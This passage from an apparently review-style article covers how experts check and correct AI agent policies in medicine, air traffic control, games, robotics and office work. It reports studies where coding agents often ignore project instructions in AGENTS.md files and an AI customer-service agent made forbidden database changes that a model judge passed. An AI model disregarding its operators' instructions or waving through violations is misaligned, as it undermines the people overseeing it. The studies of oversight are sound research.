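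But this judgement depends on the map, and compressing six measurements into two dimensions can put dissimilar patients side by side. The map covered only the 568 states the software selected as most important. Mishra and colleagues don't report whether the outlying state was a fault or whether the researchers considered the drugs appropriate.

Two of the three said that the questions helped them think through other possibilities, and one of them singled out "why not". One expert asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response, and wanted more annotations for people who don't know computer science. Another wanted confidence values in place of Q-values, the policy's estimates of future reward. Relabeling Q-values as confidence would not meet that request, because a Q-value can be high even if very little data supports it.

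### What experts ask for

The table combines the requests and reactions from these studies. Each row is based on a small sample, and often on a few people within it.

| Design requirement | Support | Risk when checking a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Professional terms and realistic quantities | Some of the 24 clinicians, one of the three HIV researchers | A familiar term may have a different definition in the policy |
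| Contrast with the expert's own choice | Some of the 25 fellows, two of the three HIV researchers | The expert's choice may be wrong |
| Comparison with peers | Some of the 24 clinicians and the 25 fellows | Common practice may be wrong, as three of the 24 warned |
| The data behind the advice | Some of the 25 fellows, one of the three HIV researchers | Past records omit bedside findings |
| Less explanation of routine decisions | Some members of the six teams and the 25 fellows | A fault in a routine decision may go unnoticed |
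| Questions on demand | Two of the three HIV researchers | The expert may not think of the right question |

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of tools that make predictions, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their mental model. Developers could help by using the clinicians' vocabulary, but they could also meet the request by leaving out anything surprising, which would hide faults. Four interviewees valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view.

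Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine, and experts in other fields may have different needs. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) examines air traffic controllers' need for explanations of advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft.

The order of information also matters. Fellows in the cue study wanted to form their own impression of a patient before seeing the AI's description. For a policy check, a developer could ask the expert to choose an action for a case, then reveal the policy's action and let the expert ask why the policy didn't choose theirs. This would record the expert's standard before the policy could influence it. The software should also suggest some questions, such as why two similar patients get different drugs, because an expert who sees one case at a time has no reason to ask about the other.

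## Expert examiners who grade an agent by watching it

An air traffic instructor decides whether a trainee is competent by watching the trainee control simulated traffic and noting what went well or badly. Examiners can assess an agent the same way, without reading code, rules or a summary. They can spot departures from professional standards that a score may not reflect. But they see only the situations in the exam, and they often can't tell why the agent took an action.

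### A trainee's exam for software

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the first course that new controllers take at NATS, the UK's leading air traffic service. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional piece of airspace. Over 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors helped the researchers choose which objectives to keep for software. The exam covers four of the course's six areas of competence:

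- **Safety:** keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and ensuring that they will stay apart
- **Controlling:** giving effective instructions, such as turning one aircraft so that another can climb
- **Planning:** taking future traffic into account
- **Coordination:** handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height

The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

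Agents can practise on the training exercises but, like trainees, don't see the exam exercises beforehand. Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and marks each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

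There is no fixed pass mark. A candidate is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error, but may fail for repeated errors. This approach suits assessing a policy, because a fault that recurs across runs probably comes from the policy rather than from an unusual situation in one run.

The exercises contain carefully designed conflicts, which an inaccurate simulator could remove. Carvell and colleagues therefore replayed trainees' recorded instructions in their own simulator. In the three exam exercises, the average horizontal error was at most 0.26 nautical miles. At least 92 per cent of aircraft stayed within the limits instructors had suggested, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

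### How well examiners agree

A grade is of little use if another examiner would have given a different one. To test whether examiners agree, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios lasting about 30 minutes. Some runs were by human trainees and others by agents.

The mean Spearman's rho between pairs of instructors' rankings of the runs was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

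The two statistics are not independent evidence. For m instructors and no tied ranks,

mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 gives (4.48 − 1) / 6 = 0.58, almost exactly the reported rho.

This level of agreement is good enough for a panel but modest for a single examiner. If r is the typical correlation between two examiners, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k examiners as

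kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.59, this gives about 0.81 for three examiners and 0.91 for seven. In the exam itself, only one instructor watches each run, so more instructors would help with a close decision. But seven instructors watching 19 half-hour runs at normal speed would need a combined 66.5 hours.

Examiners can agree on a grade even if they would have handled the traffic differently. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had 34 controllers solve six conflicts six times each. A few were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much space they left. Comparing an agent with one controller's solution would therefore count many acceptable actions as errors, whereas examiners who grade against a shared standard can accept several solutions.

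### Failing on safety without losing separation

Carvell and colleagues tested two prototypes. Hawk follows a decision tree whose rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the planned routes and heights of aircraft until they are safe and efficient. Neither has a learned policy in the strict sense. The same exam would work for a neural network, since examiners only need to see its actions, but these results do not show how well a learned policy would do.

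In the table, "pass" stands for a satisfactory mark from the assessor and "fail" for an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety because they had not *ensured* separation, although the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent in their comments. For Hawk, the assessors listed one unsafe clearance (an instruction to change height or heading) and six failures to ensure separation.

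Two aircraft lose separation if, at any moment, they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Anyone can check this from a recording of the flight. Whether a controller ensured separation also depends on what could have happened, because the controller's instructions have to keep the aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow, whatever the weather or the pilot's response time.

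Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 33,000 feet and another, at 29,000 feet, will cross its path in four minutes. An agent clears the lower aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet. At 2,000 feet per minute, it gets there in three minutes and crosses 2,000 feet above the other. At 1,000 feet per minute, it reaches 33,000 feet just as the paths cross. A careful controller would first clear it to 32,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb after the aircraft had passed. If the simulated aircraft climbs quickly, neither instruction leads to a loss of separation, but only the careful controller's instruction keeps the two aircraft separated whatever the climb rate.

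A developer whose reward penalised only loss of separation would have found no safety fault in these runs. The instructors noticed one because they teach the stricter standard. Once they have stated that standard, a developer can test for it by rerunning each clearance in simulation with slower climbs and later responses. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical objectives and reward functions and refine them with expert feedback.

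Some grades also depend on the techniques the instructors were taught. Falcon did worse than Hawk on controlling partly because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Because the instructors all learned similar techniques, their agreement doesn't show whether an unfamiliar path is a fault or an improvement. Developers can, however, check the instructors' written reasons.

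### From criticism to repair

Hawk's developers learned from the reports what to fix. In the first round, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft had not reached their agreed exit heights. One aircraft missed its height by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk had not tried to make it circle while it changed height. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority, and in the second round every aircraft reached its agreed height.

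The assessor had also criticised Hawk's planning as short-term. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, the assessor graded Hawk's planning as satisfactory, citing the early positioning.

Hawk was probably retested on the same three exercises, which its developers had read about in the first reports. Some of its improvement may therefore not carry over to new traffic. New exercises would be a better test.

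Hawk was also easy to repair because its developers could edit its rules directly. To fix a neural policy, they would have to change the reward or the training situations and retrain it, which can also change how it behaves in other situations.

### A learned goalkeeper and its critics

Expert criticism can improve a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to position the goalkeeper in the video game EA SPORTS FC 25. A professional goalkeeper helped them define the training situations and the reward. Early versions easily beat the game's hand-written goalkeeper but moved erratically. With expert advice, the researchers decided that smooth movement mattered more than pure performance.

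The learned goalkeeper saved 73.5 per cent of shots in an automatic test, compared with 65.6 per cent for the hand-written one. An experienced player who didn't know which one was in goal also scored less often against the learned goalkeeper, in 25.3 per cent of games compared with 29.1 per cent. That difference could be chance, because even with 400 games against each goalkeeper its standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

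Professional goalkeepers and the studio's testers also judged how the agent played. One goalkeeper praised its positioning and the way it moved forward as a striker approached. The study reports these judgements as comments rather than grades on a common scale, so they are weaker evidence than the air traffic instructors' grades.

When a tester found a situation the goalkeeper handled badly, the team turned it into an automatic test. Each test specifies the positions and speeds of the players and the ball, and a condition the goalkeeper has to meet. For example, if a striker threatens the right post, the goalkeeper should move towards it. The collection grew to 344 tests. The learned goalkeeper passed 91.5 per cent and the hand-written one 94.0 per cent, although the team had written the first tests with the hand-written one in mind. These tests check whether the goalkeeper acts sensibly,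 even if the striker would have missed.

The team also built training scenarios from three difficult failures and retrained the policy on them one at a time. Half of each training batch came from earlier experience, to preserve what the policy had already learned. The table shows the policy's success rate at each stage.

| Situation | Original | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
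| Final phase of ordinary training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failure 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failure 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Failure 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each repair improved the policy in the situation it targeted, but later repairs undid some of the earlier gains. The first repair also nearly eliminated the policy's few successes in the second situation. An expert who watched only the repaired situation again would have missed this. After retraining a policy, developers need to repeat the old tests as well as the new one.

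### Situations the exam does not contain

Sestini and colleagues used special scenarios because a full football match gives a goalkeeper only a few important situations. The same problem limits any exam. If a situation arises at random λ times per hour on average, the chance that it never appears in T hours is

e^(−λT)

Three half-hour runs give T = 1.5 hours. A situation that arises on average once every ten hours has an 86 per cent chance of not appearing in them. Examiners would need to watch for about 30 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

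Designed exercises shorten this time by including more conflicts than ordinary traffic would, but somebody has to think of each conflict. An instructor may also generalise too readily from a few runs. A human trainee who can handle a conflict from the left can probably handle its mirror image, but a learned policy may not be able to. Tappler and colleagues found that Pac-Man agents sometimes behaved well in one direction but not in another.

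Developers could check for such gaps by giving the agent rotated or mirrored copies of an exercise and showing examiners the pairs in which its actions differ. This would also help examiners judge whether the agent handles similar conflicts consistently, since they would not have to remember one from an earlier run.

Real traffic would add situations that nobody designed. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a live "shadow" trial by Project Bluebird, the partnership behind Hawk and Falcon. The magazine Aerospace America reports that the plan for 2026 was to give an agent real-time information about aircraft. If pilots don't receive the agent's instructions in such a trial, examiners can judge those instructions but not how they would have affected the traffic.

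### The reason behind an action

Watching can also give examiners a mistaken idea of how an agent works. The assessor in the second round credited Hawk with forward planning because it positioned aircraft early. But *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) states that Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance. An agent can appear to plan ahead when it is only following a rule to move aircraft early whenever it detects a conflict. An examiner who believed that Hawk planned ahead might not test whether a sensible next step could lead to trouble three steps later.

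Procter and colleagues had controllers think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The screen listed recent clearances and marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to a selected one. For Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

The markings exposed an error in what Hawk took into account. It treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the gap would shrink by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers considered this far too cautious.

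In another case, the markings did not explain why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. The controllers recognised this as excessive control but said, "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". Hawk's developers could look for the rule responsible, but a neural policy has no such rule. Controllers got more information from Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's.

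Replaying a run may help examiners. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that keeps a history of the conflicts it found and the strategies it chose. Instructors can step through this history after an exercise and compare Mallard's choices with their own judgement, without keeping up with live traffic.

### Saliency maps and reward decomposition

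Researchers have proposed other ways to show controllers why a learned policy acts as it does. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the aircraft can turn 5 degrees left or right, or go straight. The paper reports no test with controllers.

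Its main explanation is a saliency map, a bar chart of how strongly each input affects the network's estimate of future reward. The calculation is

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

where Q_max is the highest Q-value among the three actions and s is the list of inputs. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates are the tallest. Later, the bar for the distance to the target dominates. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

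The chart does not establish that. Suppose turning left has a Q-value of 50 and going straight has 45. If moving the zone slightly closer lowers both by 10, the zone strongly affects Q_max but does not change the choice. The zone is also always in the middle of the grid in the paper's environment, so the network could learn to avoid that area without using the zone's coordinates. A more direct test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids its new position.

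Reward decomposition addresses the choice itself. The developer splits the reward into meaningful parts and has the agent estimate each part separately, so that

Q(s, a) = Q_zone(s, a) + Q_progress(s, a) + Q_exit(s, a)

In an invented example, the agent turns left for the following reasons:

| Action | Avoiding the zone | Making progress | Reaching the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
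| Turn left | −5 | −10 | 70 | 55 |

Turning left loses 20 points for progress and exit position but gains 55 for avoiding the zone. A controller could understand this comparison without knowing how the network works. Mehmeti and colleagues mention reward decomposition among their analyses but present no such figures, and their introduction lists it as future work. *Solution space path planning* (2026) cites an earlier application of the technique to aviation, but concludes that machine learning is still far from operational use in air traffic control.

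Even a correct decomposition contains only the parts that the developer put in the reward. The examiners failed Hawk and Falcon for not ensuring separation. If the reward penalises lost separation but not a failure to ensure it, no column will show that fault.

Tests of explanations with aviation professionals have had mixed results. In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested saliency maps and other displays on 26 people from industry and science, and reported that understanding improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task. Westin and colleagues, however, found no significant main effect of giving controllers more information about the reasons for advice. More detail sometimes seemed to make controllers less willing to accept the advice. That could be a good outcome, since a controller who understands unsuitable advice should reject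 it.

Controllers' need for explanations also depends on what they are doing. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, had Spanish controllers work with a conflict solver trained by reinforcement learning. During live exercises, the controllers cared more about getting reliable solutions and seeing their consequences than about explanations. In the tests of automatic control, they noticed every malfunction and took over. The researchers still concluded that explanations are useful during training, when people have time to study them.

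An examiner checking a policy also has that time. In Fennedy and colleagues' interviews, six of eight controllers said they strongly needed explanations when they wanted to learn from an AI system or understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Examiners who notice such a difference while watching can ask the developer to find its cause.

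## Agents whose rules experts write and correct in plain language

Air traffic instructors could explain what was wrong with Hawk, but its developers had to change the rules. Some newer systems make such changes without a developer. The expert reads a description of the policy and says in ordinary words what is wrong with it, and software changes the policy. By contrast, editing a language model's summary of a neural policy has no effect on the agent.

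For example, a grower might read that the irrigation controller gives dry soil 10 mm and wetter soil 12 mm when rain is unlikely, and reply, "Wetter soil should get less than dry soil." The software could satisfy this request by cutting the 12 mm to 8 mm or by raising the 10 mm to 13 mm. The correction works only if the description was accurate, the software makes the change the grower meant, and the rest of the policy stays the same.

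### Driving instructions that become code

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had lay people teach a simulated racing car by driving it themselves and by writing instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turns the instructions into a policy in four steps:

1. List the quantities that matter, such as the car's position on the track.
2. Describe in an English paragraph how these quantities should determine steering, acceleration and braking.
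3. Plan the calculations that connect them.
4. Write the calculations as a program.

The program leaves some numbers open, and training sets them by minimising

Σ ‖a − π(s)‖

over the recorded states s and the person's actions a. The instructions therefore determine what the policy takes into account, and the demonstrations determine how strongly it reacts. In a simple example, the policy compares a desired speed of 60 with a current speed of 40 and turns the difference of 20 into an accelerator setting of 0.2. Demonstrations by a more cautious driver would lead to a lower setting.

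Participants can read the paragraph from the second step, watch the car drive from any starting position, and then add or remove instructions and demonstrations. One paragraph referred to a sharp corner as "border=1". After reading it, the participant wrote an instruction to accelerate fully when "border<0.4", and the next program contained exactly that condition. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the summary gives the user and the agent a common language, so people who can't code can still control the policy's structure.

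The summary describes the policy's structure better than its numbers, because the language model writes it before training. It includes some constants but not what the policy learned from the demonstrations. If training left the car braking too gently, the summary would still describe it as slowing down for corners.

The study had 34 participants, 29 of whom reported little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Each participant decided when to stop.

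| Measure | Instructions and demonstrations | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the training track | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Usability score | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Minutes to complete | 35.9 | 28.5 |

The group that gave instructions needed 44 per cent less demonstration data, with no significant difference in speed or completion time. Their policies also performed better in situations outside ordinary training. Average speed was 8.1 points higher on new tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions, and 11.0 when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

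Participants did not clearly foresee this advantage. Those who gave instructions rated their agent higher on the training track than the other group did, but the groups' expectations for new tracks did not differ significantly (4.5 against 3.9). Reading the strategy may not have helped them judge how well it would work on new tracks, although 17 people per group could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

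When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the policies without the instructions, the cars were slower in every test, so the instructions helped. The effect of reading the summary is less clear, because everyone who gave instructions could also see the summary.

InterPReT cannot follow an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations", because training treats the demonstrated speed as correct. This would seriously limit a doctor who wanted an agent to depart from past practice.

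### Naming the feature the robot misunderstood

Instead of describing the whole policy, a system can point out what it has failed to learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method for robots that infer a reward from demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the tilt of a coffee cup and its distance from a laptop. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a movement τ is proportional to

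exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the demonstrations, so a feature the person neglected looks the same as one that doesn't matter to them.

If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the software infers that the person may not have been paying attention to that distance. The robot then displays a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations.

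Merker and colleagues tested this kind of message with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. In one condition the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, in another it first showed the movement it had learned, and in a third it named the misunderstood feature. The researchers had chosen the feature, so the message was always correct. All participants knew that the robot was supposed to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people.

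| Feedback before the demonstrations | Change in reward score | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Learned movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Name of the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the learned reward on average, and it did significantly better than the other conditions. Workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Merker and colleagues point out that participants had to move the same robot through the same task each time, whatever they were thinking about. Participants' opinions varied. One liked having a "specific direction", while another said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more".

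The improvement depended on how the software weighted features in the new demonstrations. It gave a feature more weight when a person was known to be attending to it. With ordinary weighting, the same demonstrations changed the score by −0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But there is little reason to assume that people are attending to a particular feature unless the software has asked them to.

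Participants' reports about their own demonstrations are more informative for experts who judge a policy by watching it. After seeing the robot move, participants often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they had only four aims to choose from. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them emphasised it, but they varied more in how they handled the other features. Correcting one part of a policy can therefore weaken the evidence about another part.

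### Turning corrections into rules

In *Agent Gym*, Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud describe a way for subject-matter experts to correct agents that do office work, such as processing invoices. The agent itself stays the same. A separate layer of rules detects known errors in its output and corrects them. The expert reviews a case and explains what should have happened, and a language model drafts a rule. Ordinary code then takes the draft through these checks:

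1. The rule must be in a valid format.
2. It must apply to the case the expert complained about. If it doesn't, the language model broadens it.
3. It should not apply to other cases by accident. The code tries it on a sample of past cases, and the language model narrows it if necessary.

After at most three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if it still affects other cases, and can approve it or ask for changes. Before saving an approved rule, the software checks for conflicts with existing rules, such as two rules with the same priority in the same area, and backs up the old rule set.

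The third check could make the agent less consistent. The software can remove unwanted matches by adding conditions such as the supplier's name or a range of amounts. Suppose an expert corrects an invoice from one supplier, and the same error affects 20 other invoices. If the software counts those as accidental matches and narrows the rule to the first supplier, the agent will treat otherwise identical invoices differently. Omran and colleagues want rules to cover similar future cases, but the language model has to infer which cases are similar. It would be safer to show the expert the other matches and ask which need the same correction.

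*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) applies feedback to rules that perform the whole task. In its main example, the rules find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A language model writes the rules as search patterns, using labelled examples, and revises them. The software tests each revision on separate examples before accepting it. Only the rules run when the system is used, so a reader who inspects them sees the policy itself. This policy handles each piece of text separately, so it has no steps that could undo each other.

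One rule was supposed to find quantities but also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three rules, including this one, and the system revised the rules in 92 seconds. The table shows the effect on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls if the rules miss items or match the wrong ones.

| Type of information | Feedback | F1 before | F1 after |
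|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes, such as case numbers | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Kovács and colleagues report that scores can vary by about 3 points between runs, so only the improvement for quantities is clearly larger than this variation. The drop for demographic details could be noise or a side effect of the repair.

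The rules are editable, but not necessarily by a lawyer. The pattern for case numbers is

```
(?:no\.?\s*)(\d{4,6}/\d{2,4})
```

A lawyer who can't read this notation would still recognise 1432/03 as a case number, not a quantity. Showing a rule's matches next to the rule would let the lawyer find such errors and describe them in words.

None of these four systems has evidence from experts in the agent's task. Zhu and colleagues tested lay people, and Merker and colleagues' participants had moderate experience with robots. Kovács and colleagues wrote the feedback themselves. Omran and colleagues provide a working invoice system and software tests, but no user study. The results show that software can turn some plain-language corrections into better policies, but they don't show that an accountant or a doctor would identify the faults that are worth correcting.

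### An instruction is not the policy

InterPReT and RuleChef translate language into a program that determines the agent's actions. Many agents built on language models instead receive written instructions at the start of each session. Those instructions are one input to the policy, and the network's response to them determines what the agent does. An expert who reads "get confirmation before changing a booking" knows what somebody told the agent to do, but not whether the agent follows that instruction.

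Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, measured this gap. Coding agents read project instructions from files with names such as AGENTS.md. To these files the researchers added a single rule, which required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded it in four ways:

- **Direct:** "Add the comment ..."
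- **With a reason:** the direct version, plus a clause about an audit system that uses the comment
- **Conditional:** "If you add or modify a Python function ..."
- **Prohibition:** "Never add or modify a Python function without ..."

Each agent worked on 86 programming tasks three times with each wording of the rule. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the rule. Claude Code and qwen-code are harnesses, the software that connects a model to files and tools.

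| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

One missing comment made the whole session a failure, so an agent that marks each function correctly 95 per cent of the time would pass only about 77 per cent of sessions in which it changes five functions (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). This strict scoring might account for much of Opus 5's failure rate, but not for the lowest scores in the table.

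Sonnet 5's compliance with essentially the same requirement ranged from 17.3 to 71.6 per cent, depending on the wording. Giving a reason made Sonnet 5 less compliant and gpt-oss-120b more compliant. In all three combinations where wording had a significant effect, the conditional version led to lower compliance than either the direct version or the version with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent has to detect that the condition applies before it can follow the rule.

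That could be a problem for domain experts, who often state their standards as conditions, such as "if blood pressure falls below this level, call a doctor". The evidence covers only one sentence per style and one unusual coding rule, so the effect may come from the particular sentences. But developers still have to test an instruction on cases after an expert has approved its meaning, and test it again after changing the model, because the same file can produce very different behaviour with a different model.

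### Judging whether an agent complied

A program can check whether code contains a comment, but many professional standards require human judgment. Two studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between human judges.

In Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators read 120 conversations between an AI agent and simulated airline or retail customers and judged whether the agent had complied with the company's written rules. They agreed on 65.0 per cent of the conversations. They then met to clarify the criteria and decided, for example, that an agent had complied if it made a mistake but corrected it before the end. When they independently judged the conversations again, they agreed on 74.2 per cent.

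In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated flight-booking assistant. Two annotators labelled 208 instances, each against one of four specific clauses, and disagreed on one instance. One clause required explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, and another forbade revealing internal pricing codes.

Chance does not explain the difference. Cohen's kappa corrects for it with the formula

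κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.306 in Im's second round and 0.985 in the booking study. Solving for c gives about 0.63 and 0.68, so chance agreement was similar in both.

The size of the question probably matters more, because Im's annotators had to judge a whole conversation against a whole document, and a disagreement about any clause could change the verdict. If two people agree on each of 15 clauses 98 per cent of the time, and any difference changes the verdict, they will agree on only about 74 per cent of conversations (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74). But at the booking study's rate of one disagreement in 208, it would take about 60 clauses to bring agreement down to 75 per cent, so an accumulation of small disagreements is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

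The choice of cases may also have contributed. Im selected conversations partly by how automated evaluators had disagreed about them, which may have led to harder conversations being chosen.

Another likely cause is that both annotators in the booking study were among its authors, so they may have shared an understanding of the clauses that the text alone does not convey. In the customer-service study, one annotator was the author and the other was a product manager at the same organisation who had not helped to design the study. Mishra and colleagues' result shows that people who know what a clause means can apply it consistently. Neither study tested airline staff, so it is unclear whether an employee reading the clause for the first time would apply it the same way.

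Professional training does not guarantee close agreement either, since the air traffic instructors' rankings were only moderately correlated. Asking experts about one clause at a time should still help, because they can see exactly where they disagree and rewrite that clause. At least one of the experts should not have helped write the clause.

Language models were poor substitutes for the human judges. The model in the booking study matched the human consensus in 39.6 per cent of instances. It reported violations in 77 per cent of instances, while people found them in 20 per cent. The standard model judge in Im's study was too lenient, passing all 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. Stronger models may do better, but a developer can often use ordinary code to check the agent's log against a clause such as "no change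 without confirmation" and leave the ambiguous cases to the expert.

### When plain language is harder than buttons

A task can be hard for people who don't program even when it requires no code. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 people who work with geographical data, mostly data journalists. Half were near-novice programmers, but many of these were expert cartographers.

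Each participant wrote programs to reproduce three published maps, with 30 minutes and a different tool for each map. One tool was GitHub Copilot, where they described the program in words to GPT-5. Another was cartokit, a map editor with buttons and sliders that writes the code itself. The third was a version of cartokit that also accepted written requests.

| Tool | Finished | Median time | Workload (0 to 20) |
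|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 minutes | 10.0 |
| Buttons and sliders | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Both | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |

Participants' workload was about twice as high when they could edit only in words. When they had both options, they made only 6.14 per cent of their edits in words, mostly to automate repetitive changes or when they did not know which button to use. Some said that describing an edit took more effort than making it.

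The visible controls showed participants what they could change and helped them work in small steps. Written requests to Copilot sometimes changed too much. One participant had sized power plant symbols by capacity, then asked for colours. The new program added the colours but removed the sizes, which the participant called "one step forward and one step back".

The two tools differed in more than their use of words or buttons. The researchers built cartokit specifically for maps, while Copilot is a general programming assistant. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and the participants were making maps rather than judging an agent's policy. Even so, the study is direct evidence that experts can find a task harder in their own language than with well-designed controls.

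The combined tool also limits the damage that a written request can do. Its language model can only choose from the edits that the buttons make, so the user can see each change on the map and undo it. Ziegler and colleagues added this feature to cartokit in 780 lines of code, but a developer would first have to build the controls and define the permitted edits.

An editor for the irrigation policy could work the same way. The grower would change the 12 in the table to 8 directly, which leaves no doubt about what "less" means. A written request, such as "reduce every amount by a tenth in October", would be more useful for changing many cells at once. The editor could highlight the changed cells before the grower accepts them.
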